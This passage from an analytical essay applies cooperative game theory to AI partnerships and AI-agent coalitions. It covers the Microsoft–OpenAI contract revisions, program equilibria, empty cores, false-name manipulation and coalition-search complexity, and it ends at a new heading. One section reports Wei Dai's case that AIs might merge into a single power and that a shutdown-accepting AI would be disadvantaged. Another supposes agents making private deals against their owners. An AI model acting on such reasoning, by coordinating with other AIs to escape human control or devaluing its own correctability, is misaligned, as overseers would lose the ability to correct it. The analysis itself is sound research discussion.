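Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a research organization. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained exclusive rights to its technology. But these rights didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI could declare on its own that it had built AGI.

The AGI clause created the kind of sudden shift in bargaining power that Powell warns about. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its claim to later models just when they were most valuable. This gave Microsoft a reason to prepare for a separation, and it gave OpenAI a powerful threat even if it never made the declaration.

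The companies have since revised their agreement several times:

| Revision | Whose alternatives had improved | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI could get chips elsewhere | Freedom to use other clouds | First refusal on new capacity |
| October 2025 | OpenAI had other investors and suppliers | Support for its restructuring, no more first refusal, freedom to develop some products with others | A 27% stake, rights to models through 2032 even after AGI, $250 billion in cloud orders, freedom to pursue AGI itself |
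| April 2026 | OpenAI had more cloud partners, and Microsoft had more models to choose from | Freedom to sell all products on any cloud and license its technology to others, a cap on its payments to Microsoft | No more payments to OpenAI from its own revenue, and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 whether or not OpenAI builds AGI |

In its October post, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which shows how much OpenAI could now raise elsewhere. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights on its own. Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights and architecture after AGI is reached, but its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came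 first.

The stake works like the equity in the two-year example. Suppose OpenAI moves some of its business to another cloud, which costs Microsoft 20 in profit but makes OpenAI worth 100 more. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it gains 27 and loses 20. This gives it less reason to resist OpenAI's growing independence, so the next revision is easier to agree on.

Microsoft's new freedom to pursue AGI had the opposite effect, because it improved Microsoft's alternatives. The agreement limits how much computing power Microsoft can use if it builds AGI from OpenAI's technology before anyone has declared AGI. But the limits are well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025, so they probably restrict Microsoft little at first.

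On 27 April 2026, Microsoft announced the next revision, which made its licence from OpenAI non-exclusive. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft would therefore have found it harder to keep refusing than in 2019. It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products still appear there first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

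Microsoft had been adding alternatives too. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, notes that it had added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft said in its earnings call for the quarter to March that its own MAI models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it had begun to offer MAI models to business customers. These uses fall far short of replacing OpenAI's best language models, so Claude was a better alternative to those models than Microsoft's own were.

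### Did the partnership fail?

This history can be read as a failure. Microsoft began with exclusive rights and gave them up one after another, and each company now works with the other's rivals. A dynamically stable agreement wouldn't have needed so many revisions. Investors will also offer less at the start if they expect a developer to demand better terms as soon as it succeeds. Suppose a company would invest 60 for an expected return of 80. If it expects a renegotiation to cut the return to 50, it won't invest.

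By contrast, Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) described the partnership as solidifying. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI supports this view. Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026) gives the total for the fiscal year to June 2026 as $24.1 billion. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of its total revenue. That is two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average, even though Microsoft had lost its exclusive rights by then.

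But Microsoft doesn't disclose its margin on this business, so it's unclear how much of the revenue is profit. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, about as much as Microsoft recorded in revenue from it in an average quarter. OpenAI had agreed to the $250 billion in cloud orders before the April revision, so some of the money would probably keep coming even if their partnership were weakening.

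Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is better evidence that both still have something to lose. Corden (2026) reports in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft can replace OpenAI's models in Copilot with Claude, but it would struggle to find another customer as large as OpenAI.

An agreement between only two partners can survive when their alternatives improve. Suppose they make 100 together, and what they could make apart rises from 20 to 45 for one and from 30 to 40 for the other. The surplus falls from 50 to 15, so they have much less to bargain over, but they can still agree on a new division.

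The original agreement failed, but renegotiation preserved the partnership in a looser form. OpenAI still buys computing power from Microsoft and shares revenue with it, while Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models and owns part of the company. The revisions removed the terms that would have been hardest to keep as OpenAI grew, especially the AGI clause. The companies could renegotiate because they had shares, money and long-term orders to trade under contracts that courts enforce. Labs that agree only to slow down have much less to trade when one of them pulls ahead.

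### Does faster progress shorten agreements?

Faster growth leaves less time to compensate a partner that is falling behind. Suppose A and B could work together for ten years instead of two. B can still secure 70 a year by leaving at the start, or 700, but only 20 a year once A has outgrown it. If that takes eight years, A can easily pay B enough to stay. If progress is twice as fast and it takes four years, B gets at most 400 before A outgrows it and 120 afterwards. It leaves at once, because 520 is less than 700. (If A can hide its progress, B may stay and discover the shift too late.)

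Faster progress can also make the future of the partnership less certain. In the coin-toss example, a lab stays under an even split if it values next year's money at at least 89% of this year's. Suppose it would normally value it at 95%, but each year there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough makes the labs' joint business worthless, whether or not they are still together. The lab then values next year's money from the business at only 85.5% of this year's, so the lab with the good year leaves. With the 80–20 split, both labs would stay.

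Progress doesn't shorten every agreement, however. Suppose A's growth in the original two-year example also doubles what the partners make next year, and B can still claim a fifth of it. B then gets 40 next year instead of 20, and A can keep B in the agreement by giving it all of this year's 100. Two labs that advance equally fast may not need to change their agreement. An agreement is at risk when one member grows faster than the other and the joint gain doesn't grow to match.

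The Microsoft and OpenAI revisions are only weak evidence that faster progress shortens agreements. Nine months passed between the first two in the table and six between the last two, but OpenAI's restructuring and the shortage of chips could explain the timing equally well. Some terms also became longer. The October revision extended Microsoft's rights through 2032, and Google's lease of SpaceX's chips runs until June 2029.

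A better test would be to follow many AI partnerships and record when the partners revised or ended their agreements and how each partner's alternatives had changed. If Powell's explanation is right, agreements should be shortest where one partner quickly outgrows the other and cannot compensate it enough in advance. Partnerships between labs that advance at the same speed should last longer, even if both advance quickly. If these partnerships break up just as often, the cause is probably something other than the shift in power, such as changes in chip prices.

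## What changes when the members are AI agents

Companies that pool resources rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but rival states have no such court. AI agents might keep agreements without a court because, as programs, they can show each other exactly how they will decide.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two agents meet once, and each can share its computing capacity or keep it. If both share, each gets 40. If neither does, each gets 20. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither shares.

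In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before acting. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Suppose each player submits a program that shares if the other program is identical and refuses otherwise. Both programs then share, and each player gets 40. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program refuses and the first player gets at most 20, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

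With more players, each program contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player whose program differs. Tennenholtz proves that the players can sustain any outcome they could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to. Economists already had similar results, called folk theorems, for players who meet repeatedly, but Tennenholtz's result applies to a single encounter.

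The test for identical programs is brittle, since one extra space in the text makes it fail. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that shares with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other in a chain that lasts about 20 steps on average, until one shares without running another simulation. Each earlier step in the chain copies that choice, so both players share. Against this program, one that never shares gets 50 in one case out of 20 and 20 in the rest, or 21.5 on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) also finds programs of this kind relatively robust.

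*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the range of possible deals to include lotteries. Suppose two agents want the same cluster of chips. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both insist, each gets 2, and if both yield, each gets 0. If the agents decide independently at random, the best they can do is an average of 3.125 each, but a fair lottery for the cluster gives each an average of 5.

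Two agents can run a lottery for the cluster without a referee. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2, and the first agent gets the cluster if the numbers match, while the second gets it if they differ. If either agent picks its number at random, the odds are even whatever the other picks. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with commitment devices like this, two players can reach every outcome, including lotteries, that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. Either player can still play without committing.

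The promises have to depend on the other side's program rather than on the action it takes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's. No pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements.

The programs also have to be visible, which is a problem for frontier developers because a rival that could read a model's weights could also copy them. A developer might instead show a short program that controls the shared chips and keep private the model that advises the program. Language models could help read the programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) they also write the programs.

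### Why commitment cannot fill an empty core

These equilibria protect against one player changing its program, but not against two players changing theirs together. Suppose an agent acts for each lab in the three-lab example with pairs worth 70, and the agents' programs split the 100 equally and refuse to work with any agent that runs a different program. An agent that changes its program alone gets 0 instead of 33⅓. But two agents can switch to programs that work only with each other and get 35 each. The third agent can't punish them, because they make the 70 without it.

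The core assumes that every group can make a binding deal. Better commitment makes that assumption more realistic, but it helps pairs make deals as much as it helps the full pool, and keeping every pair from leaving still takes 105 in total. *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010) proves a similar result for players who share costs: an equilibrium that no group wants to leave exists only if the core is non-empty. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) notes that an empty core can cause negotiations among three parties to fail even when bargaining costs nothing.

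Cheap contracts can even break up a pool that would otherwise last. If any two of the three labs are worth 70 together, all three stay in the pool as long as leaving costs a pair more than 3⅓. A new contract between two companies could easily cost that much, but if AI agents can write and check one in seconds for almost nothing, a pair will leave.

The order in which agents commit also matters. If all three permanently commit to the pool before any two commit to each other, the pool lasts. If two commit to each other first, they keep the 70 and the third gets nothing. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, when they still know little about each other.

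Commitment helps more with pacts to hold back. In the ten-lab example, the threat to dissolve the pact after one departure was hard to believe, because the other nine would each lose another 65 by carrying it out. A program can carry out the threat automatically. If all ten agents hold back only while all ten run the same program, any departure ends the pact, so no agent or group gains by leaving.

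*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) defines a stricter test for software agents, the strong core, which assumes that those left behind will punish a departure only if doing so leaves them no worse off than before. Dissolving the pact as punishment would fail this test, because the nine left behind would fall from 75 to 0. Programs that had already committed to the punishment would carry it out despite the loss.

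But an agent that wants to free-ride can use the same technology. Suppose that, before the other nine choose their programs, it commits never to hold back. The nine can then form a pact without it and get 65 each, or get nothing, so they form the pact and the free-rider gets 90.

### One agent under several names

An agent's operator can easily register it under a second name. Suppose a job worth 90 needs coding, search and verification. Agent A has two of these skills and agent B has the third. Neither can do the job alone, so they split the 90 equally and each gets 45. If A registers as two agents with one skill each, the coalition appears to have three equally necessary members. Each member gets 30, and A collects two of those shares, or 60.

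*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) calls this a false-name manipulation. Choosing a split in the core doesn't prevent it, because 45–45 and 60–30 are both in the core. The paper proves that no payment rule can prevent it while paying out the full value and treating interchangeable members equally. Those two requirements give each name 45 when there are two names and 30 when there are three, so A gets 60 instead of 45 by using two of the three names.

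Several agents can also pose as one. Suppose a job worth 90 needs a coder and a verifier, and one coder and two verifiers are available. The coder needs only one verifier and can choose either, so the only division in the core gives the coder all 90. If the verifiers register as a single agent, the coder has no alternative, and an equal split with the coder gives the verifiers 45 in total.

If payment goes to skills instead of agents, the number of names an agent uses doesn't affect its pay, but agents may then hide skills. Suppose a job worth 90 needs coding and verification. One agent can code, and another has two verification skills, either of which is enough. The Shapley value is 60 for coding and 15 for each verification skill, so the second agent gets 30. If it declares only one verification skill, that skill and coding are both necessary and earn 45 each, so the second agent gets 45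 instead of 30.

Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core to deal with all three tricks. It consists of payment rules that meet two conditions:

- For every set of skills that agents might declare, the rule chooses a division among the skills that is in the core, and it pays each agent the total for its skills.
- No agent ever gets more by declaring fewer skills.

This protection can be harsh on some members. When both verification skills are available, the core gives the coder all 90. To remove any gain from hiding one of them, the rule must also give the coder all 90 when only one is available, leaving nothing for that skill even though the job requires it.

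With four or more skills, there may be no rule that prevents agents from using false names, colluding or hiding skills and also ensures that no group gains by leaving. This is true even if every set of skills has a non-empty core. Yokoo and colleagues propose the least anonymity-proof core as a fallback. It always exists and still prevents all three kinds of manipulation, but some group may gain by leaving.

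The rule also takes a lot of computation to work out. Its designer doesn't know in advance which skills will turn up, so the rule needs a division for every possible set of skills. For n skills there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008, *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*), which is 1,023 for ten skills and more than a billion for thirty. Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues (2006), in *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, developed a shorter way to write the rule down, but in the worst case the length still grows exponentially.

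The anonymity-proof Shapley value, introduced in 2008, takes much less computation. It sets a division for the full set of skills and uses the same proportions for every smaller set. It always exists, but a group may still gain by leaving.

Any rule that pays out everything and gives agents no reason to hide skills must sometimes pay for useless ones. Suppose skills a and b together can do a job worth 90, and c and d together can do the same job. If only a, b and d are present, d is useless, and a rule that pays nothing for d pays 90 for a and b. An agent with a, b and c could therefore get 90 by hiding c, so the rule must pay it at least 90 when all four skills are present. The same holds for every other set of three skills. Adding the payments for the four sets gives at least 360 and counts each skill three times, so the rule would have to pay at least 360/3 = 120 for a job worth 90.

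Members can avoid most of this if they know who owns each agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations have adopted Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which uses signed "Agent Cards" to guard against impersonation. But a signature doesn't stop a company from registering two agents. Paying a fixed price per chip hour is a simpler defence, because a company earns the same for 100 hours whether it contributes them under one name or five.

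### Merging into a joint successor

Agents could also avoid disputes among members by becoming one agent. The computer engineer Wei Dai made the case in an email to a mailing list, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, and returned to it in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The argument runs as follows:

1. Two AIs that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to keep paying for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't.
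2. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs, but their managers and staff still have aims of their own.
3. An AI can have a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Two AIs can therefore agree on a weighted average of their scores.
4. They can build a third AI that pursues this average, and give it all their information and assets.
5. They have to check the new AI only once, while they build it. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

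Merging would then take less effort than trading, and Dai suggests that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily, which would leave a single power. The 2019 post describes two further consequences. AIs that merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't expect the same laws to protect them. And an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

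A completed merger can't break up the way a pool does, because no members remain who could leave. But the AIs still have to agree to merge, and before they do, a group can refuse and merge on its own. Suppose three AIs would be worth 100 together, A and B would be worth 80 without C, and every other group would be worth nothing. A split of 45, 45, 10 is in the core, meaning that no group could do better on its own. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, gives each AI 33⅓ if all their outside options are 0. A and B would then get only 66⅔ between them, so they would merge without C. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that this rule can also select a split outside the core in a broader class of games.

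The fifth premise is doubtful for today's AI. Developers can't reliably read a large model's goals from its weights, and either founder could hide something in the successor. The founders could limit their losses by building the successor where both can watch and transferring their assets gradually. If each has 50 and hands over 5 at a time, a founder that discovers a trick after the first transfer loses 5 instead of 50.

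Dai suggests that AIs that can't merge could each replace their own goals with the combined goals while a trusted third party checks the change. Dai adds that the process may stop when only two groups remain, because no one would be left to act as the third party.

The weights are also hard to agree on. Suppose each unit of the successor's computing power can produce either 3 of what A wants or 2 of what B wants. With equal weights, a unit spent on A's goal scores 1.5 and one spent on B's scores 1, so the successor spends everything on A's goal. Once B's weight exceeds 60%, it spends everything on B's. Weights that look fair can therefore leave one founder with nothing, unless each further unit spent on the same goal achieves less than the one before. The founders could instead agree directly on how to divide the computing power, but then they would be bargaining over shares, as companies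 do.

Each founder also has a reason to misstate its goals and alternatives. Suppose AI A could make 30 alone, AI B could make 20, and together they could make 100. If they merge and split the gain of 50 evenly, A gets 55 and B gets 45. If A claims that it could make 50 alone, it gets 65. But if B exaggerates too, claiming 60, their claims add up to more than 100, so the merger fails and both lose their share of the gain. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* finds that programs can sometimes prevent such failures by revealing private information only if the other side meets certain conditions. This helps only if the other side can check the information, and an AI's goals are harder to check than its stock of chips.

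### When separately built systems fail to agree

A pool can fail even when its core is not empty, because the members still have to agree on one split. If two agents are worth 90 together and nothing apart, every way of dividing the 90 between them is in the core. The folk theorems show that a huge number of deals are possible, but they don't help the agents choose one. Kalai and colleagues expect that talking beforehand would usually let the two sides settle on the same contract.

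Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, is less confident. His *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes how capable systems could fail to agree. They may have different ideas of what is fair, and each may refuse to give way because an agent that accepts any offer is easy to exploit. Suppose two agents would gain 90 units by pooling their chips. One brings two thirds of the chips and learned in training to divide gains by contribution, while the other learned to divide them equally. If the first insists on 60 and the second on 45, they get nothing.

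AI agents may also start with different beliefs about each other. If one side makes a threat it means to carry out and the other thinks it is bluffing, the conflict can escalate. Torges points out that such beliefs could come from accidents of training, such as the random numbers a model starts with, and that experience may not correct them.

Aligning each AI system with its developer doesn't prevent conflict between the systems. Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. Greater intelligence may not prevent conflict either. If two systems try to agree on a fairness rule, each possible rule favours one of them, so they face the same kind of dispute over which rule to use.

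The evidence that separate training leads to incompatible bargaining is mostly indirect. Torges cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. The average offer among students at Western universities was usually 42–48%, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems trained on much the same text may differ less than these societies, though Torges notes that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible systems.

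Torges thinks developers are better placed to solve the problem than their systems will be, because they don't yet know which rule would favour them. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. A joint system removes the bargaining between AIs and is harder to back out of, but the developers have to run it together. Compatible systems need little enforcement, because a developer that breaks the shared standard also makes its own agent's deals fail. Torges expects the lower costs to favour compatible systems unless there are only a few private developers and they take the danger very seriously.

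Compatible bargaining rules don't make a coalition stable if its core is empty. Suppose three agents are worth 100 together and any pair is worth 70. If all three favor equal shares, they can immediately agree on 33⅓ each, but two of them can agree just as quickly to leave out the third and take 35 each.

### Who the player is

Tennenholtz's programs act on behalf of users, and Albayaydh and Zhao note that agents on Google's protocol may represent competing companies. When an agent represents a company, the company is the player because it receives the payoff.

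When coalition members are AI agents, an owner can defect even if its agent cannot, by switching the agent off and starting another. Kalai and colleagues treat delegation to an agent as a commitment when the instructions are irreversible, but an owner that keeps control of its agent can always reverse them. The ability to shut an agent down therefore makes it safer but also makes its commitments less reliable.

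Owners can make these promises more credible by giving the program control of something they can't take back, such as a deposit. Suppose three owners split 100 equally, and any two could get 70 on their own. Two owners who replace their agents and leave together gain 3⅓ between them. If leaving also means that each forfeits a deposit of 2, they would lose 4 in deposits, which is more than they would gain, so they stay. But all three have to pay the deposit before any two make a separate deal.

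The developer that supplies the agents may be an additional player. If three companies rent agents from the same developer, that developer could use a single update to change how the agents bargain for all three. None of the companies would have broken the agreement, and they might not notice the change.

Counting owners instead of agents can also change whether the core is empty. Suppose any two of three agents can make 70 together, all three can make 100, and one company owns two of them. That company can make 70 without anyone else, while the company that owns the third agent can make nothing alone. A split that gives the first company 80 and the second 20 is stable, although the core would be empty if each agent had a separate owner.

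The reverse can happen if agents start pursuing their own aims. If one of the first company's two agents can make a private deal with the third agent and keep the proceeds, there are three players again. The split between the companies could then break down even though neither company wanted to leave.

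## How hard it is to find a stable coalition

Members of a pool who would gain by leaving together first have to find that out. With three labs this is easy, because there are only three pairs to consider. A market of a thousand AI agents has too many possible groups for anyone to check them all.

Computer scientists separate three tasks:

- checking whether a given division is in the core
- deciding whether the core is empty
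- finding the partition of the players into groups that produces the most value in total

| Players | Coalitions | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 850 billion trillion |

Given a list of what every coalition is worth, a computer can check whether a division is stable by going through the list. It can also decide whether the core is empty by solving a linear program with one constraint per coalition. Twenty players can form about a million coalitions, which is manageable, but a hundred can form about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. Researchers therefore study games that have a short description and ask whether any method is much faster than going through every coalition.

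### Games drawn as networks

*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) represents the players as points in a network. The line between two players has a positive weight if they work well together and a negative one if they get in each other's way. A coalition's worth is the sum of the weights between its members, so 4,950 weights are enough to calculate the worth of every possible coalition among a hundred agents.

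Suppose A and B are worth 40 together, and so are C and D. If all four join, cooperation between A and C adds 10 to the total, but conflict between B and D takes away 30, leaving 60. Each pair could make 40 on its own, so no division of the 60 satisfies both.

In these games, the Shapley value gives each player half the weight of each of its lines. A group that leaves keeps the full weight of the lines inside it but loses its half of the weight of the lines connecting it to everyone else. It gains only if the weights of those connecting lines add up to less than zero, which researchers call a negative cut. When there is a negative cut, the two sides are worth more apart than together, so no division of the total would keep them together. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the network has no negative cut, and Drange adds in *Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that the Shapley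 value is then always in the core.

The hard part is finding the cut. A hundred agents can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. No search is needed if every weight is positive, but if some are negative, the search is as hard as MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network in two so that the lines between the two sides have the largest total weight. 金 (2025) sketches the argument for this in a set of lecture slides. MAX-CUT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a huge number of other problems that have no known fast method.

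The members of a pool of this kind can quickly compute the Shapley value, which is a stable division if any division is. But they may be unable to tell whether a stable division exists. Checking whether a given division is stable is also hard when some weights are negative. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* that both tasks become easy if the network is much like a tree.

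These networks leave out diminishing returns. If each pair among three labs is worth 60, all three together must be worth 180, so the network can't represent the three-lab example.

### Easy to check, hard to decide

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a game by listing only the coalitions whose members gain something from working together. Any other coalition is worth the most it can make by splitting into groups on the list. This makes it easy to check whether a division of the payoff is stable, because only the listed coalitions need checking. If an unlisted coalition could gain by leaving, at least one listed group inside it could too.

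Deciding whether the core is empty is still NP-complete. The proof has much the same structure as the three-lab example. In one case, there are six agents and two labs, X and Y, and certain teams of three agents can do jobs worth 3. Three larger coalitions are worth 12 each: all six agents with X, all six with Y, and X with Y. Adding these three values gives 36 and counts each agent and lab twice, so a stable division needs a total of at least 18.

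X and Y can make 12, so the six agents have to make the other 6. They can do this only if two of the possible teams cover all six without overlapping. In that case, paying each agent 1 and each lab 6 is stable. If every two teams share a member, the agents make only 3, the total is 15, and the core is empty. It is easy to check which case holds for six agents. With three hundred agents and thousands of possible teams, we would have to decide whether some hundred teams cover every agent without overlapping, a problem that is NP-complete in general.

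The hard part of finding a stable coalition is working out how much the whole pool could produce. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if this amount is known, a linear program with one constraint per listed coalition can quickly determine whether the pool can be stable. Members of a pool that is already running know what it earns, though perhaps not what it could earn with a better plan. Even when the amount is known, the problem stays hard if members can pay each other only inside the full pool and not after they leave.

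Deciding whether the core is empty can be intractable even in very simple markets. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (2026) draws on a result by Benedek and colleagues that shows this for games in which players form partnerships, every partnership is worth the same, and each player can have at most three.

### Finding the best groups

If merging two groups never loses value, the best partition is a single group containing everyone. In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues give reasons a merger might lose value, including communication overhead and possible antitrust penalties.

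The standard exact method is dynamic programming, which starts with the smallest coalitions and works up. Suppose agents A, B and C are worth 20 each alone, AB is worth 60, AC 50, BC 30 and all three together 75. B and C are worth more apart than together, so the method records 40 as their highest total. For all three agents, it then compares 75 for keeping them together with 80 for AB and C, 70 for AC and B, and 60 for A and the best arrangement of B and C. The highest total is 80, with A and B together and C alone.

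The method involves checking every way to split every coalition in two. Each agent is in one part, in the other part, or outside the coalition, so n agents require about 3ⁿ steps. For twenty agents, that is 3.5 billion steps, far fewer than the 52 trillion ways to partition them into coalitions.

Each extra agent triples the work of finding the best way to divide agents into coalitions. The fastest dynamic programming method in *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and nearly an hour for 27. At that rate, 30 agents would take about a day and 40 about 170 years. The method saves time by splitting coalitions of only some sizes. With four agents, for instance, it can reach every partition without splitting a group of three. A newer program in *Subspace-Focused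 Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) cut the worst case for 22 agents from 12.3 seconds to 7.9, about what the older program would save by leaving out one agent.

Sandholm and colleagues found the only search that guarantees any fraction of the best total worth after checking as few as 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, or 524,288 for twenty agents. It checks the full pool and every way of splitting it in two, so every coalition appears at least once. The best partition of twenty agents contains at most twenty coalitions, and none of them is worth more than the best coalition found, so the search finds at least a twentieth of the best total, as long as no coalition has a negative worth. A twentieth is a poor guarantee, but checking one more partition, with every agent alone, doubles it to a tenth.

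Only approximate methods exist for hundreds or thousands of agents. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly splits and merges groups and explores the partitions between one good solution and the next. On one standard type of test problem with up to 20 agents, it found the best partition in 91% of cases, while two earlier programs found it in 7% and 5%. For larger problems, nobody knows how close its partitions are to the best one. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) aims to find near-optimal partitions in a reasonable number of steps by looking for solutions with a sparse structure.

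### Looking for underpaid coalitions

Methods that approximate the core also avoid checking every coalition. The basic procedure in Gemp and colleagues picks a coalition, raises its members' pay if they are underpaid, and then lowers everyone's pay equally so that the payments again add up to the total.

In the example of three labs where each pair is worth 60, suppose A starts with 50 and B and C with 25 each. B and C together get 10 less than they could earn as a pair, so each gets 5 more. The payoffs now add up to 110, which is 10 more than the three labs have to divide, so each lab gives up 3⅓, leaving 46⅔, 26⅔ and 26⅔. Each further round removes a third of the remaining shortfall, and the payoffs approach 40, 30 and 30, which is in the core.

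Their full method samples coalitions at random and searches for the smallest shortfall that any division must leave, so it finds the least core when the core is empty. They ran it on voting games with 100 players and on a game whose players were 1,000 pieces of data. In the voting games, it usually came closer to the least core than an earlier sampling method given the same computing time. But they could measure the remaining shortfall in those games on only 50,000 sampled coalitions out of about 10³⁰.

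*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes a way to pay the creators of web pages that a language model uses to answer a question, with a more selective search for underpaid coalitions. The method finds the best division for a few coalitions, looks for others that this division underpays, adds them and repeats. With a random search for underpaid coalitions, it needed 3 to 17 times fewer language-model calls than the earlier sampling method for similar or better results. When a language model suggested which coalitions might be underpaid, the typical number of calls fell from 8,192 to between 64 and 145, though the remaining shortfalls were usually somewhat larger.

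Convex games allow much stronger results. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the exact least-core value for n players in at most 2n − 2 rounds, or 198 rounds for a hundred players. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024) gives a method that finds a stable division from a moderate number of noisy observations, if the core is large enough. But convex games always have a stable division, so these methods don't help with a pool whose stability is in doubt.

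### Does difficulty protect a coalition?

Greco and colleagues credit Deng and Papadimitriou with the point that realistic players can't use unlimited computing power to make decisions. This limit suggests but doesn't prove that a pool with an empty core could last because nobody can find a profitable way to leave.

There are so few frontier developers that an analyst could go through every possible grouping in a spreadsheet. The six companies at the White House meeting in September could form 63 different coalitions and be divided into groups in 203 ways. Estimating what two of them would be worth together is much harder, because the necessary information is missing, and a faster algorithm wouldn't supply it.

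Some hardness results work against the pool. In Conitzer and Sandholm's games, a member that wants to leave can easily check the list for an underpaid group, but the pool has to work out the most it can produce, which is hard, before it can tell whether any division would hold.

To be sure that a division is stable, a pool also has to check that no coalition could do better by leaving, whereas members who want to leave need to find only one better deal. Suppose twenty agents belong to two teams of ten, and either team can do a job worth 100 that needs doing only once. The core is empty, and under an even split each team gets 50 less than it could earn alone. But only about one coalition in 500 contains a complete team, so a hundred random checks would probably find nothing wrong. With two teams of fifty, only about one coalition in 560 trillion does. The members of each team, however, may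 already know that they can do the job alone. Harris and colleagues use a similar example to show that mistakes about a tiny fraction of coalitions can greatly change how stable a pool appears.

The hardness results also describe worst cases, and typical cases may be much easier. For example, a pool whose members mostly help each other has few negative weights, and a chain of suppliers looks much like a tree. Shortcuts do not always work, however. The rule of calling in only agents that add net value did very well in Eslami's main simulation, but it reached as little as 66% of the best attainable value when agents made each other more valuable or when the estimates of their value were noisy. Both conditions seem likely in real teams.

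Difficulty could matter in markets with thousands of agents. An agent in a market of 1,000 can join 999 different pairs, 498,501 groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²¹ groups of ten. If it costs one cent to estimate what a group would be worth, the agent can check all its pairs for $10 and all its groups of three for about $5,000. It can never check all its groups of ten. A pool in such a market is therefore fairly safe from a departure that needs ten particular strangers, and from smaller ones that would gain each member less than the search costs. It isn't safe from agents that have already worked together. (Agents built on language models also make mistakes when they compare coalitions, so some may leave a pool that suits them.)

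This protection would also be unequal, because the company that runs the market can see which agents work well together. It could find profitable departures far more easily than any member could, and charge the agents for an introduction. It could also keep quiet about departures that would hurt its own business.

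## What language-model agents do when they form coalitions

An agent that could gain by leaving a pool won't necessarily leave. The core assumes that players compare payoffs correctly and care only about their own, but language-model agents may do neither.

### Six agents that choose their groups

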